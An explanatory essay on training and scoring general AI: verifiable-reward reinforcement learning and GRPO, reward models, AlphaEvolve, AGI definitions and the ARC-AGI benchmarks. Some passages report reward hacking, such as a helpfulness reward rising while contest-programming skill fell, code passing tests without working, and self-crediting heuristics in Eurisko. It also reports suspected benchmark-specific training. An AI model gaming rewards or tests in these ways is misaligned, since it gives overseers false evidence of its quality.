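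The original design assumes that a system that gets better at its task also gets better at rewriting its own code. This probably holds for programming, but it doesn't hold for poetry. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore let the system edit the procedure that proposes improvements as well as the part that does the task. Its gains on Polyglot were comparable to the original's, and it also improved at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots. Versions without an archive made little or no progress. Some of the improved procedures, such as keeping a record of past performance, also helped in a new field, grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues caution that the tasks and the method of evaluation stayed fixed throughout, and that they have not shown improvement that continues without limit.

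## How far can checkable answers and human judgement take training?

The Darwin Gödel Machine could improve itself because people had already written tests that marked its programs automatically. Much recent progress in language models also depends on automatic marking. Developers look for other tasks where they can recreate the conditions that Go gives a learner. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, lists these conditions in a post quoted by Willison (2025). The environment has to be resettable, so that a learner can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that something can score them. Go, mathematics problems with known answers and programming exercises with tests all meet these requirements.

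### A reward from an answer key

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the policy is a language model and its action is a complete written answer. The reward comes from a verifier, a procedure that checks whether the answer is correct. The best-known published example is in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek started with a 671-billion-parameter model that had learned to predict text, and trained it into R1-Zero without showing it any worked solutions.

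The paper prints one of the mathematics problems from its data. Some positive numbers a₁, a₂, …, aₙ add up to 17, and Sₙ is the smallest possible value of

√(1² + a₁²) + √(3² + a₂²) + … + √((2n − 1)² + aₙ²)

The task is to find the only n for which Sₙ is a whole number. Each square root is the long side of a right-angled triangle. Laid end to end, these sides form a path that goes 17 units across and 1 + 3 + … + (2n − 1) = n² units up. The shortest such path is a straight line, so Sₙ = √(n⁴ + 289). If this equals a whole number m, then (m − n²)(m + n²) = 289. The two factors must be 1 and 289, because 17 × 17 would make n zero. So n² is 144, n is 12 and Sₙ is 145.

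The verifier doesn't have to follow any of this. It reads the number that the model has put in a box at the end and compares it with 12. One update then works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the problem. Suppose four of them end with 12 and the other twelve end with something else.
2. The verifier gives each right answer a reward r of 1 and each wrong one 0. (DeepSeek also rewarded the correct layout, which makes no difference here if all 16 answers have it.)
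3. The training program compares each reward with the rest of the group by calculating an advantage, A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so A is +1.73 for the right answers and −0.58 for the wrong ones.
4. The program adjusts the parameters to make the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to A.

The last step is the simple update rule that Turner discussed, with A in place of the reward. The full method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), raises the average over the group of

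min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · D

Here ρ is the answer's new probability divided by its old one, and clip keeps ρ between the two limits. If ε were 0.2, once a right answer had become 20% more probable, raising its probability further would add nothing to the objective until the model wrote a new set of answers. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β is a small constant, 0.001 for R1-Zero.

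GRPO doesn't need a value function because the group's average reward shows how hard the question is for the model. If only one answer in 16 is right, its advantage is 3.87. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. An answer that reached 12 through two mistakes that cancelled out would get the same advantage of 1.73 as a sound derivation.

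DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent as the model went back over its own work. The reward did not specify this habit, but it may not have been wholly new. DeepSeek notes that the web pages in the original training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models.

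### New abilities or better odds?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether such training adds abilities or only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

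Suppose the original model, called the base model, solves problem X in 20% of its attempts and problem Y in 2%. Training raises its success rate on X to 90% and lowers its success rate on Y to 0%.

| Model | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 11% | 99.7% |
| Trained | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is four times as good as the base model with one attempt, but half as good with 256. Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

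Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the reasoning behind the base model's right answers to 25 school mathematics problems that it could solve but rarely did, and found at least one correct derivation for 24 of the problems. It is also almost impossible to pass a full set of programming tests by guessing. Making the trained models' answers more random didn't close the gap. By contrast, a distilled model, which learns from worked solutions written by a stronger model, stayed well ahead of its base model however many attempts both had.

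One possible reason is that when none of the sampled answers to a question is right, GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero, so training can't reward a solution that the model never produces. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this a critical challenge for methods that reward only the final answer, and notes that one variant of GRPO discards such questions.

Even so, making correct answers more likely can amount to a new ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would find every solution after an astronomical number of attempts. Random play would likewise eventually produce every brilliant game of Go, and AlphaGo Zero started from random parameters, so one could say that its training only made good moves more probable. But a solution is useful only if it can be found in a feasible number of attempts. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and a model gets each step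 right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the proof about once in 170,000 attempts. If training raises that 30% to 90%, it will succeed about one time in three. Training that only makes a model more reliable at short steps could therefore let it solve long problems that were previously impractical.

Yue and colleagues left open whether longer training would eventually overtake the base model. The largest models they tested were about a twentieth the size of R1-Zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can go beyond the base model if it follows a curriculum, a planned order of problems. This is plausible because practice on easier problems could make right answers to harder ones common enough to appear among the 16 samples.

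### Wei's five conditions

AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes a general rule. The ease of training an AI to do a task, he claims, is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He has five conditions in mind:

- Everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- It is possible to check many solutions at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
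- The check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

A sudoku takes a while to solve but is easy to check. Anyone can invent a new diet in a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years. People can make a task easier to check by writing an answer key or a set of tests beforehand.

DeepSeek's experience supports the condition that checking must be fast. The finished R1 model solved 49.2% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, up from 42.0% for the company's earlier model. DeepSeek attributes the modest gain to slow tests, which had kept it from doing much reinforcement learning on software engineering.

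Wei's own evidence is weaker. He notes that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions and that AI has solved most of them, but he also says that a benchmark that failed those conditions would struggle to become popular. If so, we can learn little from popular benchmarks about how AI does on tasks that are hard to check. "Proportional" is also too strong, because nobody has a unit of verifiability. The safe with the ten-digit code satisfies the first four conditions perfectly, yet a learner could hardly do better than guess. Wei suggests averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems to get a graded score, which helps if the problems share a skill but not if there is only one safe.

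### AlphaEvolve

Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May of that year. It searches for better computer programs, and a program can also construct a mathematical object such as an arrangement of hexagons. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes its loop:

1. A person writes instructions, a simple starting program and an evaluator that scores any program the system produces.
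2. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from its database and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model proposes a change to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. The best correct programs go into the database, and the process returns to step 2.

AlphaEvolve's database can use MAP-Elites, so an unusual program may survive even if a different kind of program scores higher. According to the white paper *AlphaEvolve*, the system improved the best known methods for 14 kinds of matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the schoolbook method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and also works for complex numbers.

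AlphaEvolve did this without training the language model further. As Wei says, the system in effect overfits to a single problem, which is fine when that problem is valuable and unsolved. This makes AlphaEvolve good evidence that search with an automatic evaluator can make discoveries, but much weaker evidence about general intelligence, because solving one problem doesn't make the model better at the next.

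People also do more of the work than the five steps suggest. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. They knew roughly what they wanted, but had to see what the system did with one evaluator before they could write a better one. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* says that in mathematics a person must certify each result unless a computer can check the proof.

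### Substitutes for an answer key

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) names complex biology, clinical medicine, ecosystems and social science as fields that often lack cheap, clear and reliable evaluators. Writing a helpful letter lacks one too. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes some of the substitutes available to developers. One is to reward agreement among a model's attempts. This works if the model's mistakes differ from one attempt to the next, but it reinforces any mistake that most attempts share.

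A more common substitute is a reward model, a network that learns to predict which of two answers people would prefer. It gives each answer a score s. In the usual design, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

This is the Elo formula on a different scale. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that people choose A is 0.73. Training lowers the loss −log(predicted chance of the actual choice), which is 0.31 if people chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. The trained reward model can score any number of new answers without further human judgements. It gives a learner a single scale, as Go does, but one based on opinions instead of wins.

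A language model can also supply the judgements. To train its reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had an earlier language model compare pairs of answers. DeepSeek ran each comparison four times with the answers in random order, because models can favour whichever answer comes first. It kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner, and balanced the lengths of winning and losing answers so that the reward model wouldn't learn to prefer long ones.

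A model can also judge an answer against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer must contain. DeepSeek used a very short one to select worked solutions that no simple rule could mark. The judge was given the question, a reference answer and the new answer, and told to accept the new one only if both its reasoning and its conclusion fitted the reference. A rubric makes a judgement easier to inspect than a bare score. But whoever writes it has to know in advance what a good answer looks like, so an excellent but unexpected answer may lose marks.

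### Goodhart's law

All these scores are proxies, measurable stand-ins for something harder to measure. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, suppose each paragraph of padding makes an answer 1 point less useful, but a reward model that otherwise scores usefulness correctly has learned a slight bias towards length and adds 1.5 points per paragraph of padding. An answer worth 6 points without padding scores 6, but with four paragraphs of padding it is worth 2 and scores 8. The reward model might have ranked ordinary answers quite well, since few of them contained much padding, but training searches for whatever scores highest and so finds the exceptions.

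DeepSeek saw something like this when it trained a model with its helpfulness reward. The reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell. DeepSeek calls this reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the reward was meant to capture. The experiment shows that optimising for the reward made the model worse at contest programming, which the reward didn't measure. It is less direct evidence that the answers became less helpful, because Codeforces doesn't measure helpfulness.

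Because of this risk, DeepSeek used no learned reward models for reasoning problems, and it used preference rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in its last round of training. Answer keys and test suites are harder to exploit, but a model can still write code that passes the tests and does nothing else properly. This problem hardly arises in Go, because the reward is the result of the game, which is all that players want.

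### From checkable work to the rest

If skill at checkable tasks carried over to everything else, developers could mostly do without proxies. DeepSeek's results at each stage of R1's training give some evidence on whether it does. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard test models on open-ended requests, with another language model judging the answers.

| After this stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
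|---|---|---|---|
| A first set of worked examples | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| More examples, including writing | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with mixed rewards | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Training DeepSeek's model on reasoning raised its mathematics score by 15 points, but little of that skill carried over to open-ended work, where one score rose by less than 6 points and the other fell slightly. The big improvement in open-ended work came in the last stage, when DeepSeek added preference rewards.

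The last row probably overstates the improvement. DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's own prompt format to collect the preferences for its reward model, so R1 was trained to satisfy a judge very similar to the one that tested it. Votes by people are better evidence. In January 2025 R1 shared first place on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers, in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. But these voters only said which answer they preferred on reading it, whereas Silver and Sutton want grounded rewards to supply the sort of feedback people could give after following the advice.

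The table comes from one model of early 2025, and there are reasons to expect both more and less transfer elsewhere. Rechecking an argument for mistakes should help in law as well as in algebra. But a model that learns to test a solution by substituting it back into an equation has no equivalent test for a eulogy. Transfer to uncheckable work is also hard to measure, because it requires judges, who reintroduce the faults of the proxies.

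### Two gaps

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, think the harder problem is that both the verifiers and the concepts used to write solutions come from outside the system. They distinguish a "vocabulary gap", the difficulty of inventing new concepts instead of recombining old ones, from a "verifier gap", the difficulty of judging whether a new concept is worth keeping.

Under one proposal, a useful new concept must meet two conditions. It must shorten the solutions to a family of tasks by more, in total, than the length of its definition, and it must make some tasks solvable that the system couldn't solve before within its search budget. Suppose a system has ten basic operations and can try a million sequences of them. A solution that takes eight operations is one of 10⁸ sequences, so the system will probably never find it. If the system defines an eleventh operation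 that performs five of those eight steps, the solution shrinks to four operations. There are only 11⁴ = 14,641 sequences of that length, so the system can try them all. The definition is five operations long and each use saves four, so two uses save more than the definition adds.

Cao and Yang's two conditions don't work together as written, because they treat an unsolvable task as having a solution of infinite length. If a concept makes such a task solvable, the total length before was infinite. If every task in the family is now solvable, the concept meets the first condition however long its definition is. If any task remains unsolvable, the total is still infinite and no concept can meet that condition. Applying the first condition only to tasks that were already solvable without the concept would fix this.

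Cao and Yang place existing systems on a ladder of autonomy:

| Level | What the system can change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Its answer, without feedback from a verifier | An ordinary chatbot |
| L1 | Its candidate solutions, in a loop with a fixed verifier | AlphaEvolve |
| L2 | Some of its concepts, within tasks and tests that people supply | DreamCoder |
| L3 | Its concepts and its standards of success | None |

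DreamCoder closes the vocabulary gap on a small scale. It solves programming tasks, looks for fragments of code that recur in the solutions, and saves them as new operations for later use.

The verifier gap covers two situations. Sometimes the standard of success is clear but checking takes a long time, as in a drug trial. A system can then use a surrogate, such as a model that predicts the outcome from early results, and correct it when the real outcome arrives. In other cases the standard doesn't exist yet. Cao and Yang argue that nobody could have measured the full value of concepts such as entropy, gene or algorithm when they were new, because much of it lay in theories and technologies that the concepts later made possible.

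They say that no current general AI system clearly reaches L3. This is a judgement about published systems, not an experimental result, and they describe their framework as mainly diagnostic and conceptual. For example, they ask whether a model never trained on mathematics would invent the concept of number after seeing five apples, seven chairs and three people. They answer that no current system does this, but cite no attempt to test it.

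The argument also overstates how separate the second situation is from ordinary checking. A new concept often passes an existing test first. Physicists used entropy to explain the limits of heat engines, a problem they could already state, long before anyone applied it to information. AlphaGo Zero discovered new corner sequences although its only standard was winning. New standards can also develop under a fixed outer one. Natural selection favoured reproduction throughout, yet it produced humans, who invented mathematical proof. But that took a very long time, and it doesn't show that a present-day training run could do the same.

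A fixed verifier can reward a concept that is useful now, but the system will discard one that becomes useful only later unless it has some reason to keep it. Cao and Yang suggest letting a population of agents preserve ideas that seem useless, as scientists do when they follow their curiosity. They mention a partial exception to their claim, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which changes its evaluators along with its agents.

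Changing the evaluator can also create new problems of the kind Goodhart's law describes. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko revised the rules of thumb by which it judged what was worth pursuing, and some rules gained high ratings by assigning credit to themselves. Cao and Yang propose recalibrating any surrogate against real outcomes. A drug trial will eventually provide some, but there are none for a concept that nobody has found a use for.

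## How can general ability be scored when no single task defines it?

The lack of a standard of success is a problem for testing as well as for training. Even with a thousand tasks, somebody has to choose them and decide how to combine the results. In their 2011 post, Goertzel and Wigmore suggested a more serious problem, which is that a half-built general intelligence might do worse on every test than a much simpler program written for that test.

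### The half-built mind

Researchers roughly agree on some signs that a system has reached human-level AGI, such as a robot earning a university degree under the same rules as other students, but not on what would count as halfway there. Goertzel and Wigmore list several candidates for halfway, including making coffee in an unfamiliar house, answering questions about a story, and learning to play an arbitrary video game. Each task seems central to some researchers, while others think a narrow program could do it with a trick.

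To explain this, they imagine that human-level AGI needs ten components. A system with all ten matches a person, one with eight is badly impaired, and one with six or seven can hardly do anything. They call this mutual dependence cognitive synergy. Their stronger hypothesis, "tricky cognitive synergy", adds that for any task, some far simpler system will outperform one with only six of the components. This could happen because a component that has to work with nine others is harder to build than one with a single job. A team that had built six good components would then lose to narrow programs on every test, so its scores would not show its progress.

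Goertzel and Wigmore say that they have proved nothing and that the ten components are a simplification. Based on their hypothesis, they advise developers not to worry much about a lack of impressive intermediate results. But a project on the wrong path would also lack such results, so the hypothesis gives no way to distinguish it from a project on the right path.

One commenter, Russell Wallace, proposed a test made of many different tasks, and Goertzel replied that the ranking would depend on how people weighted the tasks. Another, Richard Loosemore, wanted to examine how a system had acquired a skill, so a coffee-making robot would interest him only if it had a history of learning such things. Goertzel answered that a programmer could build in the finished skill and have the robot reveal it in stages. Later measures have developed both ideas and met both objections.

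### Ten abilities at ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the compound test. It defines an AGI as having at least the breadth and level of mental skill of a well-educated adult. The test covers ten abilities, each worth 10 points. They come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew up by finding which mental tests the same people tend to do well on.

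| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Many of the questions are easy for people. For one, the system must summarise the ending of a novel draft that the user showed it the day before. People grade the answers, and the paper accepts that different graders may reach different totals.

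GPT-5's scores count against the simplest version of the ten-component account, which implies that the model should hardly have worked. It had no long-term memory storage and earned less than half marks in four other abilities, yet it got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. The comparison is loose, because Goertzel and Wigmore's components are parts of a mechanism, while the scores measure kinds of performance. Users can also make up for a missing ability. Hendrycks and colleagues describe people putting an entire codebase into a model's prompt because the model can't remember it. That works for a short job but not for one that depends on weeks of accumulated experience, so the missing ability may matter more on long tasks.

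A total can hide such a gap. Suppose system A gets 10 points in nine abilities and 0 in memory storage, while system B gets 9 points in all ten. Both total 90, but A will forget by tomorrow whatever it learns today. The geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, would give B 90% and A 0%. But it would also give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 0%, hiding all the progress between them. And if A's memory score rose from 0 to 0.1 points, its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 63%. Hendrycks and colleagues use a similar example of a system with amnesia, and recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

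The equal weights are also a choice. GPT-5 would score 29 out of 30 (97%) if only knowledge, writing and mathematics counted, but 4 out of 20 (20%) if only the two kinds of long-term memory did.

In the 2011 discussion, Goertzel also objected that a map of human abilities may not fit machines. People who are good at verbal analogies tend to have many other useful abilities, but the programs that solved analogies at the time could do nothing else useful. Large language models are much less narrow, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies in which many of the models' abilities rise with the computing power used in training. But GPT-5 combines skill at mathematics with an inability to form new memories, which in a person would be a sign of a medical disorder, so the human map doesn't tell us much about what else such a system can do.

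*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind including Shane Legg, proposes a stricter procedure. It also lists ten faculties, though not the same ten. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Evaluators would test each faculty with unpublished tasks that an independent party has checked. They would give the same tasks, instructions and tools to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and report the percentage of people the system outperforms.

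This gives every faculty the same unit and requires no weights, because the results aren't added up. It also makes "average" a surprisingly high standard. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share is larger, but most people would still fall below the median in something.

So far the framework is a plan without results. Burnell and colleagues say that existing tests leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also want evaluators to test whole systems, including any built-in tools. These tools can change what a test measures. If a system can search the web, for example, a history quiz tests its searching rather than its memory.

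### Learning a lot from a little

François Chollet, an AI researcher, took an approach closer to Loosemore's. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argued that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. AlphaGo Zero, for example, practised on more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. Chollet's formal definition gives a system more credit for tasks that differ from what it has met before, and less credit the more prior knowledge and experience it needed.

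His practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three, in which one rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has two attempts at applying the rule to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that every puzzle has a different rule, and that the rules need only ideas that children usually have before the age of four, such as objects and simple counting. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

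The early results look like what Goertzel and Wigmore feared. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answered without step-by-step reasoning did badly for years, but scores rose from late 2024 with models that reason before answering. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in March 2025. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC-AGI-1 was by then saturated, meaning the best systems scored too high for the test to separate them, and ARC-AGI-2 was close to it.

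### A game without instructions

The third version, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), replaces puzzles with 135 short video games. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. A model learns from its prompt only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar pictures, and they checked that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too alike if one program that solved both was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

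Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level the first time they saw it. The foundation's statement that humans solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all.

The score compares actions. For each level, h is the number of actions taken by roughly the median person among those who finished it, and a is the number the system took. The level score is

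S = min(1.15, h/a)²

or 0 if the system didn't finish. The cap of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from distorting the result. (As printed, the formula squares the cap and so allows 1.32, although the paper's text gives 115% as the maximum.) Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the score is

E = (S₁ + 2S₂ + 3S₃ + 4S₄ + 5S₅) / 15

but never more than the weighted share of levels finished. The final score is the average over all games. Thinking is free, since only actions in the game count. For example:

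| Level | Person's actions | System's actions | Level score | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 50 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 50 | not finished | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 4.47, so the system scores 4.47/15, or about 30%, on a game in which it finished four of the five levels.

When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. It didn't finish most of the levels by weight, so the harsh squaring doesn't explain the low score. The foundation stops a run once the system has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so even the slowest permitted finish scores (1/5)², or 4%, on that level. With a total of 0.5%, the model can have finished at most an eighth of the levels by weight.

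The choice of baseline affects the score. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the original scoring compared systems with the second-best of the ten players and gave Opus 4.6 only 0.25%. The 0.5% comes from an April revision that uses the more lenient baseline.

### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 raised it to 30.2% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

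The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes observations to a model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it saves, which is a little like playing chess while remembering only what you wrote on a card after each move. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long histories.

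Astra was also cheaper to run with the adapter, at about $19,000 against $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Most of the gap between the two headline scores therefore seems to come from memory rather than reasoning effort. This fits the idea of cognitive synergy quite well, since one better component made the existing ones much more effective.

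Whether Astra's 99.9% counts as the model's own score depends on what people want to measure. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. His rule seems right for judging a product, and it fits the advice of Burnell and colleagues to test whole systems. Measuring progress between models requires keeping the harness the same. Many reports, including TNW's, compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparable score for Astra is 62.7%.

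In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued for letting models remember. The paper describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. Sol scored 38.3% with these settings, compared with 30.2% for Opus 5. But Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) note in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* that Sol's score is for the 25 public games, which the ARC Prize Foundation made easier than the private ones it uses for official scores.

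Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. In OpenAI's announcement of the model, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The qualification "on the benchmark" matters because a high score can come from preparation as well as from general ability.

### Practising for the test

ARC's designers kept their official puzzles secret so that nobody could memorise the answers, but secrecy no longer protects a test from Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these puzzles, hardly anything in the format is new to the model. The foundation believes that this happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended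 it. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given a puzzle as a grid of numbers, it wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. Those are ARC's colour codes, and the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the codes.

Similar doubts apply to Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after ARC-AGI-3's format became public. The Decoder compares its ARC-AGI-3 results with those on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 was well ahead of Anthropic's Fable models on ARC-AGI-3 but statistically level with Fable 5 on Witness. In one Witness game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning says this is consistent with training on the genre. ARC Prize credits better reasoning instead. Both could be true, and one private test can't show what data Anthropic used.

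A harness can also contain preparation. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one public game but stayed at 0% on another, presumably because the harness's builders had supplied strategies that suited only some games. A newer harness appears to be more general. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a program that predicts the next screen. The harness then checks the program against everything the model has seen, uses it to search for a plan, and stops the plan at the first wrong prediction. On the public games, this raised Claude Fable 5's score from 58.7% in an ordinary coding harness to 99.2%. It also helped GPT-6 Astra win all 21 public games in DiG-bench, a text-based test of hidden rules that appeared in August 2026. But Astra had already won 19 of them with a basic harness, so this newer test may soon be too easy as well.

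Liew (2026) makes a more drastic claim in *Explore Before You Solve*, that strategies with no intelligence can solve all 25 public games, ten of them in a single blind step. This is hard to reconcile with the foundation's checks, which required that a million steps of random play beat no level after the first. A software error appears in Liew's logs just before one game registered as solved, so Liew may have found a bug rather than an easy game.

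Even without cheating or bugs, the same score can come from different ways of learning. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud during 144 winning runs on the public games and compared them with the written records of AI agents. In half the human runs, players described some rule only roughly, for instance that an enemy follows them, without working out its exact delay. Agents using three specially built harnesses did so in 14% of their winning runs. People also tried things out without a particular hypothesis more often than the agents did.

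The agents identified about 7% to 11% of the games' mechanisms before seeing them at work, compared with 4% for people. The agents may know more about games, which would help only with problems that resemble games. The comparison is limited because it covers only winning runs and because people speak less exactly than a program writes. The researchers suggest that future tests include mechanisms that defy familiar expectations.

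### Hidden goals are still goals

A critic could say that ARC-AGI-3 is more like Go than it seems, because every level has a winning position that the designers chose and the software can recognise, even though the player isn't told what it is. *ARC-AGI-3* lists "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests, but a player who works out what the designer wanted has inferred a goal rather than set one. Someone choosing a research topic or bringing up a child can't find a preset goal by experimenting.

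A test of general ability needs a standard of success, even if the ability itself doesn't, because otherwise nobody could score the test. In ARC-AGI-3, the standard changes from game to game, and players must work out what it is before they can pursue it. This makes the benchmark similar to a practical version of Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure. Game designers choose the environments, and human performance sets the scale for scores.

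That is a good answer to anyone who thinks general ability can't be scored at all. It doesn't fully answer the critic, though, because a perfect score shows only that a system is good at discovering and achieving goals that someone else has fixed. Such a system could still be unable to judge what is worth doing when nobody has set a goal.

### One scale for many tests

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. They took 16 months to reach 90% on ARC-AGI-2, and six months to reach 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 under its more favourable harness. The foundation expects to keep writing new versions because it aims to measure whatever gap remains between AI and people. But a score of 50% on one version isn't equivalent to 50% on the next, so tracking progress over many years requires linking scores across tests.

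The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, does this with a formula that is close to Elo's. It treats each test as an opponent. The expected score of model m on test b is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. Epoch AI collects results from dozens of tests and finds the values of C, D and α that fit them best. As with Elo, only differences in capability affect the predictions, so it fixes the scale by assigning numbers to two reference models.

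Suppose α is 1 for two tests. Model A scores 80% on the easier one and 20% on the harder one, so their difficulties differ by 2.77. Model B has taken only the harder test and scored 50%, so its capability equals that test's difficulty and is 1.39 above A's. The formula predicts that B would score 94% on the easier test. A chain of such overlaps can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they never took the same test.

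Saturation is damaging because the formula magnifies small differences between scores near 100%. Rising from 50% to 50.5% on a test corresponds to a capability gain of 0.02. Rising from 99% to 99.5% takes the same number of additional correct answers but corresponds to a gain of 0.70, 35 times as much. A little luck or a few faulty questions can therefore look like a large advance.

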